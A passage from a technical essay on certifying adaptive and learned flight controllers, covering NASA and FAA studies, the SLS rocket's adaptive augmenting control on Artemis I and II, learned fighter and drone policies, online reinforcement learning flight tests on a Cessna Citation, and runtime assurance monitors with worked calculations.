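A simpler safeguard is to limit how far the controller can change. Wilkinson and colleagues make this one of the two main safety requirements for their example controller, whose parameters must stay within predetermined ranges that guarantee stability and controllability. The other requirement is that the control error must shrink to nearly zero.

A range of gains wide enough to help after damage may let a mistaken adaptation bring a healthy aircraft close to instability. The damaged A-4D needs a gain of 0.93 at sea level, which leaves the undamaged aircraft a gain margin of only 1.2. Checking that every constant gain in the range is stable is also not enough, as the Rohrs example showed.

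Monitors can check properties during flight that engineers could not establish beforehand. Jacklin describes NASA's Confidence Tool, which uses a statistical model to estimate how reliable a neural network's output is while the network learns. On the X-38, a prototype crew return vehicle, engineers added small elevator and rudder movements at chosen frequencies and calculated the stability margins from the response during the flight. The results agreed well with simulation. Jacklin suggests extending this method to adaptive controllers, where it would measure the margin that the F-15's network could not detect. Like the F-8C's test signal, however, the method must disturb the aircraft.

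A monitor must also trigger some response when it detects a problem. The F-15's network had a usable backup, but Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a controller meant for unforeseen failures may not, in which case its safety may rest entirely on the analysis done before flight. Even with a backup, suddenly switching controllers could upset the aircraft.

### What the NASA and FAA studies recommend

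Jacklin sees two options when engineers cannot prove that a controller is reliable in every condition. They can narrow what it has to do, which makes the verification plan more specific, or they can add monitors that check it continuously in flight. He recommends better measures of adaptive performance and common simulation models for comparing controllers. He also proposes testing the learning algorithm separately, on an invented aircraft whose correct parameter values are known. Passing this test would show that the algorithm can find the correct values when they exist, though not that it would work on a real aircraft with many more parameters.

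Jacklin suggests supplementing DO-178B with a safety case, a document that identifies the hazards and argues, with evidence, that the designers have controlled them. The European nuclear industry already used such documents. Rushby (2009) makes a similar proposal in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*. He argues that standards work well in conservative fields because they incorporate the lessons of earlier systems, but are likely to work less well where new designs arrive faster than experience accumulates. Jacklin cautions that evidence that designers followed every best practice may not show that the system is safe, though he adds that software that satisfies DO-178B could also be unsafe.

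*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a study for NASA by Rockwell Collins and SIFT, covers a wider range of systems, including software that would make a human pilot's high-level decisions on unmanned aircraft. It sorts adaptive and intelligent algorithms into categories and identifies the certification gaps for each.

Wilkinson and colleagues also concluded that adaptive systems were too varied for a general answer. NASA Langley carried out the first phase of their study, and Honeywell, which had built the MH-96, carried out the second. The Honeywell team examined one representative flight controller. It compares the aircraft's response with a model of the expected response, and it applies updated parameters only after a pilot's command or a detected fault. The team set five safety objectives for the whole system and proposed ways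 to meet them.

| Safety objective | Examples of the proposed means |
|---|---|
| Show during development that the adaptation is stable and converges | Lyapunov proofs, computer analysis of mathematical models |
| Keep it stable and converging in flight | Limits on inputs and learned values, monitors with recovery logic |
| Let it control the aircraft only when appropriate | Engagement logic that uses the aircraft's health monitoring |
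| Prevent dangerous jolts when it engages or disengages | A gradual change between controllers, learning before engagement |
| Stop it from learning from noise or drifting | A dead band, updates only when there is enough excitation |

The last objective turns Åström's advice after the Rohrs counterexamples into a safety requirement. The applicant would now also have to specify and verify the logic that practical engineers had added around the adaptive law.

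They mainly recommend that engineers first build a safety case, then derive the system's requirements from it, and then verify the software under DO-178C. They regard DO-178B as inadequate and prefer DO-178C because it and its supplements define how to replace some testing with mathematical analysis. In particular, they recommend formal methods, which use logic to check every behaviour that a model allows. They think this approach would fit within the existing regulations without major change. But they caution that some of the necessary tools did not yet exist, and they ran out of resources before assessing every DO-178C objective. They recommend trying the whole process on a real controller, and suggest L1.

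Jacklin relies mainly on simulation, while Wilkinson and colleagues rely mainly on proof. Wilkinson and colleagues have the better argument about coverage, because no test campaign can sample every value the controller might learn. But formal methods would not have caught the problem that Rohrs and colleagues found, because it lay in the theorems' assumptions about the plant and not in the software. Wilkinson and colleagues also call for engineers to validate their assumptions and monitor them in flight. This is probably the most important item on their list, and one of the hardest, because the first sign that the model omits a lag may be the oscillation itself. Engineers would need tests with real actuators and structures to find out how much lag the proof must allow for.

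### The rules on learning in operation

No authority appears to have certified a civil aircraft whose primary control law adapts in flight. Jacklin knew of none in 2008. Wilkinson and colleagues reported in 2016 that no commercial aircraft used such controllers, although Boeing was using adaptive control in production versions of the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a guided bomb. Nguyen's 2018 talk *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* still had the certification gaps on its agenda. This record does not show that an authority would refuse such a controller, because gain scheduling works well enough on most aircraft that manufacturers have had little reason to apply for certification.

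A network that has stopped learning is much easier to certify. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss one that estimated the fuel level from sensors in an aircraft's tanks. Engineers trained it during development, then fixed its weights and showed mathematically that its output stayed within bounds between the test points. For such networks, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend complete and correct training data, separate data for verification, and a safety argument that covers the whole operating range. Engineers should also show that the means of updating the network is disabled, so that it cannot start learning again in service.

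The first official guidance on machine learning in aviation drew much the same line. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine-learning applications covers models that developers train before approval and then freeze, and excludes learning in operation. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" systems, which no longer change, from "learning" systems, which continue to change, and treats assuring each kind as a separate problem. SAE and EUROCAE were drafting a standard for developing aeronautical products that use machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, and had also limited its first version to models trained offline. These were the positions in 2024, and later editions may differ.

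Omitting online learning from guidance does not prohibit it. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that an FAA advisory circular describes one acceptable way to comply with a regulation, and that an applicant may propose another. A manufacturer with an adaptive controller would therefore have to persuade the authority both that the controller was safe and that the method used to show this was adequate.

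## The adaptive controller on NASA's Moon rocket, 2012 to 2026

NASA approves its own rockets, so it could fly an adaptive controller with people aboard without applying to the FAA. The controller flies on the Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket that sends the Orion spacecraft and its crew towards the Moon. The SLS steers by swivelling its four main engines and the nozzles of its two solid-fuel boosters. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, its adaptive controller borrows concepts from the X-15.

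The need for adaptation is less obvious in a rocket than in a fighter. A rocket follows one planned path for a few minutes, so engineers can schedule its gains in detail. In *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023) concede that there is little reason to adapt while the rocket and the weather stay within the expected range. They wanted adaptation to protect against errors in the model. In 1995, engineers had the wrong frequency for a bending vibration in a Conestoga rocket. Its controller reacted to the vibration and went into a limit cycle, which used up the hydraulic fluid that moved the nozzles. In 1998, a Delta III also ran out of hydraulic fluid after a different modelling error led to excessive roll commands.

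The SLS also had little room for such mistakes. Its design had met every stability requirement, but "with little excess margin", according to *Space Launch System Implementation of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (Wall, Orr and VanZwieten, 2014).

### A gain that returns to one

NASA calls its method adaptive augmenting control. A conventional controller with scheduled gains works out how far to swivel the engines, and the adaptive part multiplies that command by a number, k, which is separate for pitch, yaw and roll. When k is 1, the conventional controller works as designed. Poor tracking of the reference model raises k, unwanted oscillation lowers it, and otherwise it drifts back to 1.

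In 2012 Orr and VanZwieten, in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, published the original law:

k = 0.5 + g

dg/dt = a · e² · (1 − g/1.5) − α · g · y − β · (k − 1)

Here g is the adjustable part of the gain. The tracking error e is half the rocket's attitude error, plus the rate at which that error is growing. y measures oscillation. The computer calculates it by taking the engine command, filtering out the slow movements that ordinary steering requires, then squaring and averaging what remains.

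The law itself limits k. The first term falls to zero when g reaches 1.5, so k cannot rise above 2, and the oscillation term fades as g approaches zero, so k cannot fall below 0.5. The last term is a leak like those described earlier, except that it pulls the gain towards the conventional design instead of towards zero.

In their simulations, Orr and VanZwieten set a to 500, α to 50,000 and β to 0.05. Suppose k is at 1, so g is 0.5. The rocket is 2 degrees off its intended attitude and the error is growing by 0.5 degrees per second, which makes e 1.5 degrees per second, or 0.0262 in radians. The engine command also contains a fast ripple of 0.1 degrees either way, which makes y about 0.0000015. Then

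dg/dt = 500 × 0.0262² × (1 − 0.5/1.5) − 50,000 × 0.5 × 0.0000015 − 0 ≈ 0.23 − 0.04 = 0.19

The computer updates the gain 50 times a second, so one step raises k from 1 to 1.0038. If the error and the ripple persisted, k would settle at about 1.54. A ripple of 0.3 degrees would make the second term nine times as large, and the gain would fall. Once the error and the ripple stopped, the gap between k and 1 would halve every 14 seconds.

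The version that flew has a slightly different form:

k = F · limit(1 + K_e · y_e − K_s · y_s)

Here y_e measures the tracking error and y_s the oscillation, K_e and K_s are constants, "limit" keeps the result within the permitted range, and F is a filter that smooths it. The gain depends only on recent events, so the controller does not build up lasting knowledge of the rocket, unlike the F-15's network, which was meant to do so for a damaged aircraft.

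### Differences from the MH-96

| | MH-96 on the X-15 | Adaptive augmenting control on the SLS |
|---|---|---|
| How it detects oscillation | Filters the controller's output and compares the ripple with a preset size. Saturated electronics could hide the ripple. | Filters the engine command, then squares and averages the ripple. The digital filter does not saturate in that way. |
| What raises the gain | Too little oscillation | Poor tracking of the reference model |
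| Where the gain rests when nothing is wrong | As high as the loop can bear, with essentially no gain margin | At 1, which keeps the conventional design's margins |
| How far the gain can move | Up to a maximum that was sometimes far above critical | From half to twice the scheduled gain |

The most important difference is that the MH-96 had to find a suitable gain for every flight condition, while the SLS controller uses scheduled gains by default and adapts only when they perform badly.

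Orr and VanZwieten wrote in 2012 that saturated electronics had contributed to the loss of the X-15, and that digital filters removed this danger. The NASA review that Orr led two years later instead attributed the loss to the structural filters and the rate-limited actuators. Digital electronics cannot make an actuator faster, and the SLS's engines can also swivel only so fast. The rocket relies on the oscillation term to deal with this limit by lowering the gain before the oscillation grows.

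The upper limit doesn't guarantee stability either. Launch vehicle designers normally require a gain margin of 6 decibels, a factor of two. On a rocket with exactly that margin and no faults, a k of 2 would bring the loop to the edge of instability. Orr and VanZwieten allow the limit to be slightly higher, because a rocket that needs that much gain is presumably not behaving normally. If the gain rose for the wrong reason, the oscillation term and the leak would have to bring it down.

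All ten simulated cases used the same adaptive settings. Adapting the gain made little difference in three cases and improved performance slightly in three others. In the remaining four, the conventional controller lost the rocket or probably broke it, while the adaptive version kept control. In one of these four, the air's tendency to turn the rocket over was three times as strong as the designers had assumed, and the gain k rose towards 1.5. In another, the first bending vibration had a frequency 30% lower than expected and appeared twice as strongly at the sensor. There, k dropped almost to 0.5 as soon as adaptation began, 10 seconds after liftoff.

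### A fighter that flew like a rocket

In late 2013 NASA tested the software on a modified F/A-18. ExecutiveGov reported 40 evaluations on the first flights, on 14 and 15 November, and VanZwieten and colleagues count 95 rocket-like trajectories in all. A research computer ran the rocket's pitch controller and a simulation of the rocket, and a dynamic inversion controller made the fighter copy the simulated motion. In each run, the fighter started with its nose about 35 degrees up and lowered it for about 70 seconds at 0.75 degrees per second, close to the SLS's average pitch rate before the boosters separate.

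The engineers tested the gain in normal conditions, with sluggish control, and with unstable vibration or sloshing fuel. VanZwieten and colleagues report that the tests confirmed the design. Most of the faults existed only in software, as on the F-15. VanZwieten, Gilligan and colleagues describe a more physical test in *In-Flight Suppression of an Unstable F/A-18 Structural Mode*. The engineers destabilised one of the fighter's own structural vibrations, and the adaptive controller suppressed it.

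The results were worse when a person steered. NASA was considering a manual mode for use after booster separation, so two pilots flew 25 of the trajectories by hand, with and without adaptation. Hanson, Miller and colleagues describe six cases in *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control*: a normal rocket, one with two engine-steering failures at separate times, one with two such failures at once in a wind shear, and three in which the gain was too high.

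Even with the normal rocket, adaptation increased the pilots' workload and left their oscillation ratings equal or worse in three of four comparisons. When a pilot moved the stick fairly quickly, the command contained frequencies that the controller treated as unwanted vibration. The controller lowered the gain, so the rocket responded less and the pilot moved the stick harder, which lowered the gain again.

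In the case where two engines stuck during a wind shear, the gain should have stayed near 1 until the failure and then risen towards 2. On Pilot A's first attempt, the gain swung between 0.5 and 2, and he rated the tendency to oscillate 5 on the scale of 1 to 6. On his second attempt, he stopped trying to follow the path tightly. The gain then behaved much as it did under the autopilot, but he still rated the tendency to oscillate 4.

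Adaptation helped pilots when the gain was too high. Pilot B completed the run with it, but without it he set the simulated fuel sloshing so strongly that the rocket exceeded its load limit after 48 seconds. In the case with unstable bending, adaptation only delayed the simulated structural failure.

Hanson and colleagues recommended against combining adaptation with manual steering unless NASA changed the design. They thought filtering the pilot's commands would be easier than changing the adaptive law. They also noted that a crew would probably steer by hand only after a failure, when people tend to move the controls more aggressively.

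### How NASA accepted it for a crewed rocket

NASA made the adaptive controller part of the standard SLS design in November 2012, before finishing most of the testing. VanZwieten and colleagues list principles that made this easier, including a simple law, limits tied to the conventional margins, and the ability to switch the function off or remove it. From 2014 to 2016, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center and the SLS programme jointly examined the controller's stability. *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) explains what each of the methods used could establish.

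The engineers learned little about adaptation from the usual bulk simulations. Each set varied about 450 characteristics of the rocket and its surroundings, but the conventional controller handled every combination, so k hardly changed. Doubling most of the variations made little difference. The main exception was at booster burnout, when uneven thrust turned the rocket sideways and adaptation improved the response.

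Engineers had to change the control law before a Lyapunov proof was possible. In the version under review, the gain was adjusted using one error signal but multiplied a different error signal, and the theory required the same signal for both. The engineers also had to square the error and rearrange the part of the controller that removes steady errors. The resulting proof covers the terms that raise the gain and return it to 1, but not the oscillation term, which most resembles the MH-96. It also ignores the limits on the gain and the actuators.

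No known method could prove the oscillation term stable, so the engineers used describing functions, which approximate how a nonlinear component responds to a sine wave. VanZwieten and colleagues say this analysis helped them choose the settings and remove some unintended behaviour seen in simulation.

A changing gain might destabilise a rocket that was stable at every fixed gain, so the engineers separately used the circle criterion to judge whether the gain limits of 0.5 and 2 were reasonable. The criterion gives a range within which a gain can vary at any speed without destabilising an otherwise linear loop. It is cautious because it allows for gain changes that the adaptive law might never make. But it assumes that the gain depends only on the present moment, which is not true of the SLS.

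To measure the benefit of adaptation, the engineers shifted the conventional gain in a detailed simulation until the rocket became unstable. Adaptation increased the gain margin by an average of 5 decibels, a factor of about 1.8. It also cut the phase margin, for which the guideline is 30 degrees, by about 5 degrees. The designers made adaptation less sensitive for periods when the rocket moved its engines to collect test data, and the added gain margin then fell to as little as 2.8 decibels.

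VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall also built 48 "stressing cases", faults severe enough to make the controller change its gain. They report that adaptation consistently helped, even well outside the design range, and did no harm even when the rocket could not be saved. They acknowledge that there could be failures nobody had identified.

NASA adopted most of the study's recommendations, reviewed the code and finished the flight version in 2016. It tested the software in an integration laboratory in 2019 and used the first SLS launch, which carried no crew, as the final test. Much of this followed the approach Wilkinson and colleagues proposed for civil aircraft, with proofs where possible and limits and tests elsewhere. But NASA was both the developer and the approving authority, so its approval of the SLS controller does not establish what the FAA would accept.

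### The launches of 2022 and 2026

Artemis I lifted off on 16 November 2022. Adaptation was active until the main engines shut down, and VanZwieten and colleagues publish the recorded gain in all three axes. The gain stayed within 10% of 1, except in yaw between 110 and 130 seconds, when the boosters were burning out. Even then it remained well within the range the simulations had predicted. *NASA flight software for SLS navigates through clean first launch* (Sloss, 2023) reports that the first reviews found no faults in the rocket's hardware or software.

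The roll gain was more active than expected while the core stage flew alone. VanZwieten and colleagues trace this to friction in the bearings on which the engines swivel. NASA's controls engineers had long regarded that friction as negligible, according to *Gimbal Bearing Friction in the SLS Core Stage Thrust Vector Control System*. Wall, Russell and colleagues report that responses in a ground firing of the engines had already differed from the models. When the engineers added the friction to their simulation, roll activity increased there too. The adaptive controller had therefore responded to a real unmodeled effect in flight, though a mild one that the conventional controller could handle.

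Artemis II launched with four people aboard on 1 April 2026. The controller was probably active, because it was part of the standard flight software and NASA's list of changes to the rocket before the flight does not mention removing it. The available NASA accounts do not confirm this or show how the gain behaved. A record of the gain would be useful because NASA planned to drop the boosters four seconds earlier than on Artemis I. NASA (2026) gave the time as 2 minutes and 9 seconds after liftoff, near the end of the period in which the gain had moved most on the first flight. The crew's planned manual flying was in Orion after it had reached orbit, so it did not test the conflict that the F/A-18 pilots had found.

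### How much depended on the adaptation

Artemis I is good evidence that the adaptive controller does no harm on a normal flight. It provides little evidence about whether the controller could save a failing rocket, because the conventional controller needed almost no help. The evidence that it could comes from simulations and tests on the F/A-18. More launches will add little to that evidence unless something goes wrong.

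The permitted range is just wide enough to include the gain increase that the damaged A-4D needed in the earlier example, from 0.5 to 0.93, a factor of 1.86. But the A-4D's controller could keep a higher gain after the error had gone. The SLS's gain returns to 1 when tracking improves, and the flown version also filters out constant errors, so the SLS controller would provide only part of a lasting correction.

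NASA therefore showed that engineers can assure a small, temporary adjustment to a controller that already works. The limits on k and its return to 1 are reassuring because k = 1 is safe on almost any flight the engineers expect. On an aircraft with a jammed tail, the original gains may be the problem, and returning to them would bring it back.

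## Learned controllers in real aircraft, 2018 to 2026

Engineers worked out almost all of the Moon rocket's control law by hand and left one number per axis to adapt, whereas in a learned controller, a computer works out much of the control law from data. People use "AI pilot" for three quite different designs. A frozen controller learns on the ground, and its parameters stay fixed in use. A mixed design combines a frozen network with a few coefficients that adapt in flight. A controller with online learning works out its control law in flight from the aircraft's responses. Ground tests can establish less about a controller the more it changes in flight.

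### Frozen policies in fighters

Engineers often train frozen controllers by reinforcement learning. A computer tries actions in a simulator, receives a score for the results, and tries to improve the score by adjusting its policy, the rule that turns measurements into actions.

The best-known example is the X-62A, formerly the VISTA F-16, on which the Air Force's test pilot school had flown L1 control. The Air Force and DARPA, the US military's research agency, first flew learned policies on it in December 2022. In September 2023, one of these policies flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the policy off and take over, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

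The policy chose the manoeuvres, and the aircraft's existing flight control computers moved the control surfaces. A bad policy could still have flown the aircraft into the ground or the other aircraft, but it was less able to cause the kind of fast oscillation that broke up the X-15.

Engineers changed the software on the ground between flights. According to DARPA, they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. The flights therefore tested a series of different controllers, and a good flight in December 2022 is weak evidence about the software that flew the following September. Even if a single version had flown all 21 flights without trouble, a failure rate of one flight in eight could not be ruled out at 95% confidence.

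The Swedish manufacturer Saab ran a similar experiment in May and June 2025, flying a Gripen E fighter three times with Centaur, a combat agent from the German company Helsing. A safety pilot was again on board.

### Neural-Fly

A frozen policy can handle only the conditions that its training prepared it for. Neural-Fly, a controller for small drones from the California Institute of Technology, adds a limited ability to adapt. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, start from the idea that different winds push on a drone in related ways. They write the unknown aerodynamic force as

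f = φ₁·a₁ + φ₂·a₂ + …

A neural network computes the φ terms from the drone's speed, attitude and motor commands. Engineers train the network before the flight and then freeze it. The coefficients a describe the current wind, and the controller adapts them during the flight.

The training used only 12 minutes of flight data from six wind conditions. A second network tried to identify the wind condition from the φ terms, and the training penalised the first network whenever the second succeeded. This pushed information about the particular wind out of the frozen network and into the coefficients. The engineers also limited how sharply the network's output could change in response to small input changes, because the stability proof requires this limit.

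For a single coefficient, the adaptive law has roughly this form:

da/dt = −λ·a − p·φ·(φ·a − f) + p·φ·s

Here f is the measured force, s is the tracking error, and p sets the speed of adaptation. The first term is a leak, like sigma modification. The second term corrects the coefficient when the predicted force is wrong, and the third corrects it when the drone is off its path.

O'Connell and colleagues prove that errors shrink exponentially to a small region around zero without persistent excitation. The leak makes this possible because it acts on the coefficient even when the flight supplies no information. As with sigma modification, the leak also biases the coefficient, which keeps the errors from shrinking to zero. With φ and p at 1, λ at 0.1 and a constant force of 2, the first two terms balance when a is 1.82 instead of 2.

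In a wind tunnel, with winds of up to 27 miles per hour, the learned controller's average tracking error was 66% lower than that of a conventional nonlinear controller, 42% lower than that of an L1 controller, and 35% lower than that of incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion, which calculates each control movement from the latest measured acceleration. When O'Connell and colleagues replaced the network with a constant but kept the adaptive law, the controller performed about as well as the L1 and inversion controllers, so most of the improvement came from what the network had learned beforehand. NASA's AirSTAR flights had not included a comparison of this kind.

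The Neural-Fly paper attributes the difference to delay. The L1 and inversion controllers estimate the whole force from scratch using noisy measurements, and filtering out the noise delays the estimate. Neural-Fly's network has already learned the general form of the force, so the controller has to estimate only a few coefficients in flight. Neural-Fly also worked outdoors with only on-board sensors, and with a network trained on data from a different drone. However, a drone can crash without hurting anyone, and good average tracking in a wind tunnel is weak evidence about rare failures.

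### Adding adaptation to a policy that is already trained

Hovakimyan's group proposed in 2022 adding an L1 controller to the output of a learned policy without changing the policy. The L1 controller's predictor uses the equations from the training simulation, so the controller works to make the real vehicle behave like the simulated one. The group reported better robustness in simulation and on laboratory hardware.

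The addition can't correct a policy that flies badly in the simulator or cancel a disturbance that the actuators can't oppose. The L1 critics' algebra also raises the question of how well a fixed correction loop would work in its place.

A policy can also adapt while its weights stay frozen. In 2025 Eschmann, Albani and Loianno published RAPTOR, a drone policy with only 2,084 parameters. It has a memory, a set of internal values that it passes from one step to the next, so its commands depend on how the drone has responded so far. They flew the same frozen policy on ten different real drones.

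RAPTOR is hard to classify under the regulators' distinction between learned and learning systems. Its parameters don't change in use, so it would probably count as learned. But its response to a given measurement changes during the flight, much as an adaptive controller's does, and it has no separate adaptive law for engineers to analyse. Freezing the weights does ensure that each flight can start from the same known condition, which online learning guarantees only if engineers reset the controller.

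### Learning to fly a Citation in the air

Researchers from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology went furthest towards learning in flight, using a Cessna Citation II, a twin-engined business jet that meets CS-25, the European standard for large aeroplanes. *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes the tests as the first demonstration of online reinforcement learning in an automatic flight control system for an aircraft of this class. The journal version, *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft* (2024), adds that earlier work on reinforcement learning for flight control had tested it only on models. The X-62A is an exception, though its policies were trained on the ground.

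The Citation's controller began each trial with no model of the aircraft and no training. It first identified an incremental model, which predicts changes in the motion from changes in the controls:

Δx_next ≈ F·Δx + G·Δδ

In pitch, x includes the pitch rate and δ is the elevator angle. F describes how the motion carries over from one step to the next, and G is the effect of the elevator. The computer updated F and G 1,000 times a second to best fit recent measurements, giving older data less weight. The engineers chose a forgetting factor of 0.996 for pitch, which gives a measurement half a second old about an eighth of the weight of a new one.

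The next step was to score the control law. Each moment has a cost, and the total adds up present and future costs:

V = Q·(x − x_ref)² + R·δ² + γ·V_next

Q penalises tracking error, R penalises use of the elevator, and γ discounts future penalties. The controller models V as a quadratic function of the motion, P·x² in the simplest case, and adjusts P until both sides of the equation agree. This step, called policy evaluation, is the reinforcement-learning part.

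Finally, the controller chooses the elevator movement that makes V smallest. With one measured quantity and a target of zero, the answer is

Δδ = −(R·δ + γ·G·P·x + γ·G·P·F·Δx) / (R + γ·G²·P)

If F, G and P stopped changing, this would be an ordinary linear controller with constant gains. The method is therefore indirect adaptation, like the F-8C's. The engineers set γ to 0.4, so the controller barely looks ahead, and a cost three steps away counts only 6% as much as a present one. Konatala and colleagues deliberately kept the design simple because they wanted few parameters, each with a meaning that engineers could check after a flight.

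### Limits and clearance

The team restricted the experiment heavily. The computer generated the commands itself, so no pilot flew the aircraft through the learning controller. The controller handled either pitch or roll in each trial and held the other surfaces at their trim positions. After each trial, the engineers erased everything the controller had learned. All the trials took place at 177 to 206 knots and between 6,600 and 12,000 feet.

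The motion data the controller learned from did not include airspeed or altitude. In simulation, it tracked less accurately at lower speeds, so the engineers scheduled Q with dynamic pressure, adding a gain schedule to an adaptive controller as the Air Force and Boeing had done in the 1990s.

*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team cleared its controller for flight. They began with a detailed simulation of the Citation, then replaced the controller's design model with the actual flight code. A search program looked for the combination of modelling errors that produced the worst tracking, and the engineers retuned the controller for that case. But the search varied the elevator's effect and the pitch damping by only 10% either way, whereas the damaged A-4D in the earlier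 example lost nearly half its elevator effect.

The last step before flight was a ground test with the aircraft's own sensors and actuators. *Flight Testing Advanced Control Functions on a Passenger Aircraft* (Weiser, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers moved the airflow vanes by hand and checked that the control surfaces responded in the right direction. The final version of the software had to pass the whole test. The team had no structural model of the Citation, so they could not calculate flight loads beforehand and instead watched the airframe for suspicious behaviour. The actuators were the autopilot's servos, whose limited power restricted what any experimental controller could do.

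The engineers cleared the learning controller in flight one part at a time. They first ran only the model identification and checked its results after the flight. They then added the training phase, and finally let the trained controller follow commands.

### Thirty-six trials

At first the phases ran in sequence. In the first successful trial, in November 2022, the computer moved the elevator up and down in a fixed pattern for 20 seconds to identify the model, then froze the model. It then trained the control law for 40 seconds, froze it, and followed pitch-rate commands for another 40. From August 2023 the team switched to continuous learning, in which the model and the control law kept changing after the first 20 to 25 seconds. The controller also added a small sine wave to its commands to supply persistent excitation.

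| Approach | Trials | Did not meet the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Learn, freeze, then fly | 10 | 5 |
| Continuous learning | 26 | 2 |

Two of the early failures happened because the computer estimated G with the wrong sign. Suppose that P is 50, R is 1, the elevator is at zero and the nose is rising at a steady 0.5 degrees per second when it should be still. With G at −0.1, the formula moves the elevator 0.83 degrees in the direction that lowers the nose. If G has the wrong sign, +0.1, the formula moves the elevator the same amount the other way and the nose rises faster. The controller had frozen its estimate of G, so it could not correct the error, and in one trial the Citation left normal flight.

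The stability theorems of 1980 required engineers to know the sign of the control effect. The Citation's engineers knew it, but their controller started with no model and so did not use that knowledge. The ground test could not catch a wrong sign because it checked the wiring, and the controller learned the sign later. Konatala and colleagues suggest penalising estimates with the wrong sign, which would make the controller much safer but slightly less independent of a model.

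They suspect sensor noise and delay. The angle-of-attack signal arrived about 100 milliseconds late and supplied 100 readings a second, while the model updated 1,000 times a second. The model therefore related each elevator movement to an angle from about 100 steps earlier. Even with continuous learning, the estimates of G varied widely, although the controller still followed its commands.

Roll was harder because the Citation slowly rolls away from level flight if nobody corrects it, and nothing was holding the wings level while the computer identified the model. In three early trials the roll controller failed, twice because the aircraft had left level flight. A controller that has to learn before it can fly must finish learning while the aircraft is still near a safe condition, and damage could make that time much shorter.

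To test adaptation, the team lowered the landing gear or extended the flaps. When the pilots did this before engaging the controller, it handled every configuration, though its response oscillated slightly with the flaps at 40 degrees. In December 2023, they also changed the configuration while the controller was learning. It kept following roll commands in one trial with the landing gear and three with the flaps at 15 degrees, but it failed to meet the specification in both trials where the flaps went on to 40 degrees and back.

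Konatala and colleagues consider adaptation to configuration changes validated, and the evidence supports this for moderate changes. But the controller failed both times it faced the largest change during learning, which was the closest the tests came to sudden damage. The comparison also didn't include a fixed controller, so a conventional design might have followed the same roll commands with the flaps at 15 degrees.

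The team had written 15 specifications and checked 11. The other four covered turbulence, the quality of the response (such as overshoot), handling by pilots, and engine failure. The team counted sensitivity to sensor noise and delay as checked, but they lacked accurate sensor models and could not connect the simulated aircraft to the flight computer as planned.

A test card that Weiser and colleagues reproduce allows 110 to 140 seconds per trial, so all 36 trials would take 66 to 84 minutes in total. The trials show that an online learner can take control of a real jet within about a minute, without a model, in calm and carefully chosen conditions. Seven of the 36 trials did not meet the specification, so the results can't show that failures are rare.

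### Replacing the safety pilot with a rule

On the Citation, engineers watched a display that compared the model's predictions with the measured motion, and a safety pilot could intervene. The X-62A and the Gripen also had safety pilots. This supervision made the flights acceptable, but their safety record reflects the controller and the pilot together, and nobody knows how the Citation's off-nominal flight would have ended without a pilot ready to take over.

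Runtime assurance gives the decision to take over to a simple monitor. US Air Force F-16s have carried a system of this kind since 2014. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. Here the untrusted controller is the human pilot, but the method works in the same way for a learned one. It needs four things:

1. A trusted backup controller, simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means.
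2. A boundary around the conditions from which the backup can still recover.
3. A switching rule that hands control to the backup before the aircraft crosses the boundary.
4. A proof that the backup keeps the aircraft safe from every state in which it could receive control.

An altitude floor shows how the proof works. Suppose an aircraft is descending at v feet per second, and the backup can produce an upward acceleration of at least a. The learned controller can increase the descent with a downward acceleration of at most d. Let T be the longest time from one check by the monitor, through the next check, until the backup's pull-up takes effect. The most height the aircraft can lose is then

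D = v·T + d·T²/2 + (v + d·T)²/(2a)

The first two terms are the height lost before the pull-up takes effect, and the last is the height lost during it. At each check, the monitor leaves the learned controller engaged only if the aircraft is more than D above the floor. If the aircraft is too low at the next check, the backup takes over, and the aircraft still levels out above the floor because D allowed for the delay. The same argument applies at every later check, regardless of how the learned controller works or what it has learned, as long as the controller cannot exceed d.

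For a descent at 200 feet per second, with T = 0.5 seconds, d = 32.2 ft/s² (1 g) and a = 64.4 ft/s² (2 g), D is 467 feet. A fixed boundary 300 feet above the floor would be enough at 150 feet per second, where D is 293 feet, but not at 200, so the boundary has to depend on how fast the aircraft is approaching the limit. NASA's F-15 team had met this problem in simulation, when its monitor disengaged the network too late to keep the load down.

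The guarantee fails if any assumed number is wrong. The table shows what happens if, at the last acceptable check, the aircraft is 467 feet above the floor and descending at 200 feet per second.

| What differs from the assumptions | Height the recovery needs (feet) | Lowest point |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 467 | At the floor |
| Pull-up takes effect after 1 second instead of 0.5 | 635 | 168 feet below the floor |
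| Pull-up is half as strong | 829 | 362 feet below the floor |

The calculation also assumes that the backup can pull up at once. If the learned controller has rolled the aircraft upside down, the backup must first roll it upright, and T has to include that time. The backup may have no reliable way to recover from a spin, so the monitor also has to keep the aircraft out of one. In a dogfight, a pull-up that avoids the ground might cause a collision with the other aircraft. Engineers therefore have to prove that the backup is safe against all these hazards together, which is much harder than proving it for the floor alone.

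Runtime assurance works best when the aircraft is healthy and only the learned controller is in doubt, as on the X-62A. Damage can halve the pull-up, and the proof then no longer applies to the aircraft. Engineers could plan for the weaker pull-up and always switch at 829 feet, but a healthy aircraft would lose another 362 feet of usable airspace in every such descent. To set the boundary more precisely, the monitor would have to estimate the remaining control power in flight, and the Citation's controller sometimes estimated even its sign incorrectly.

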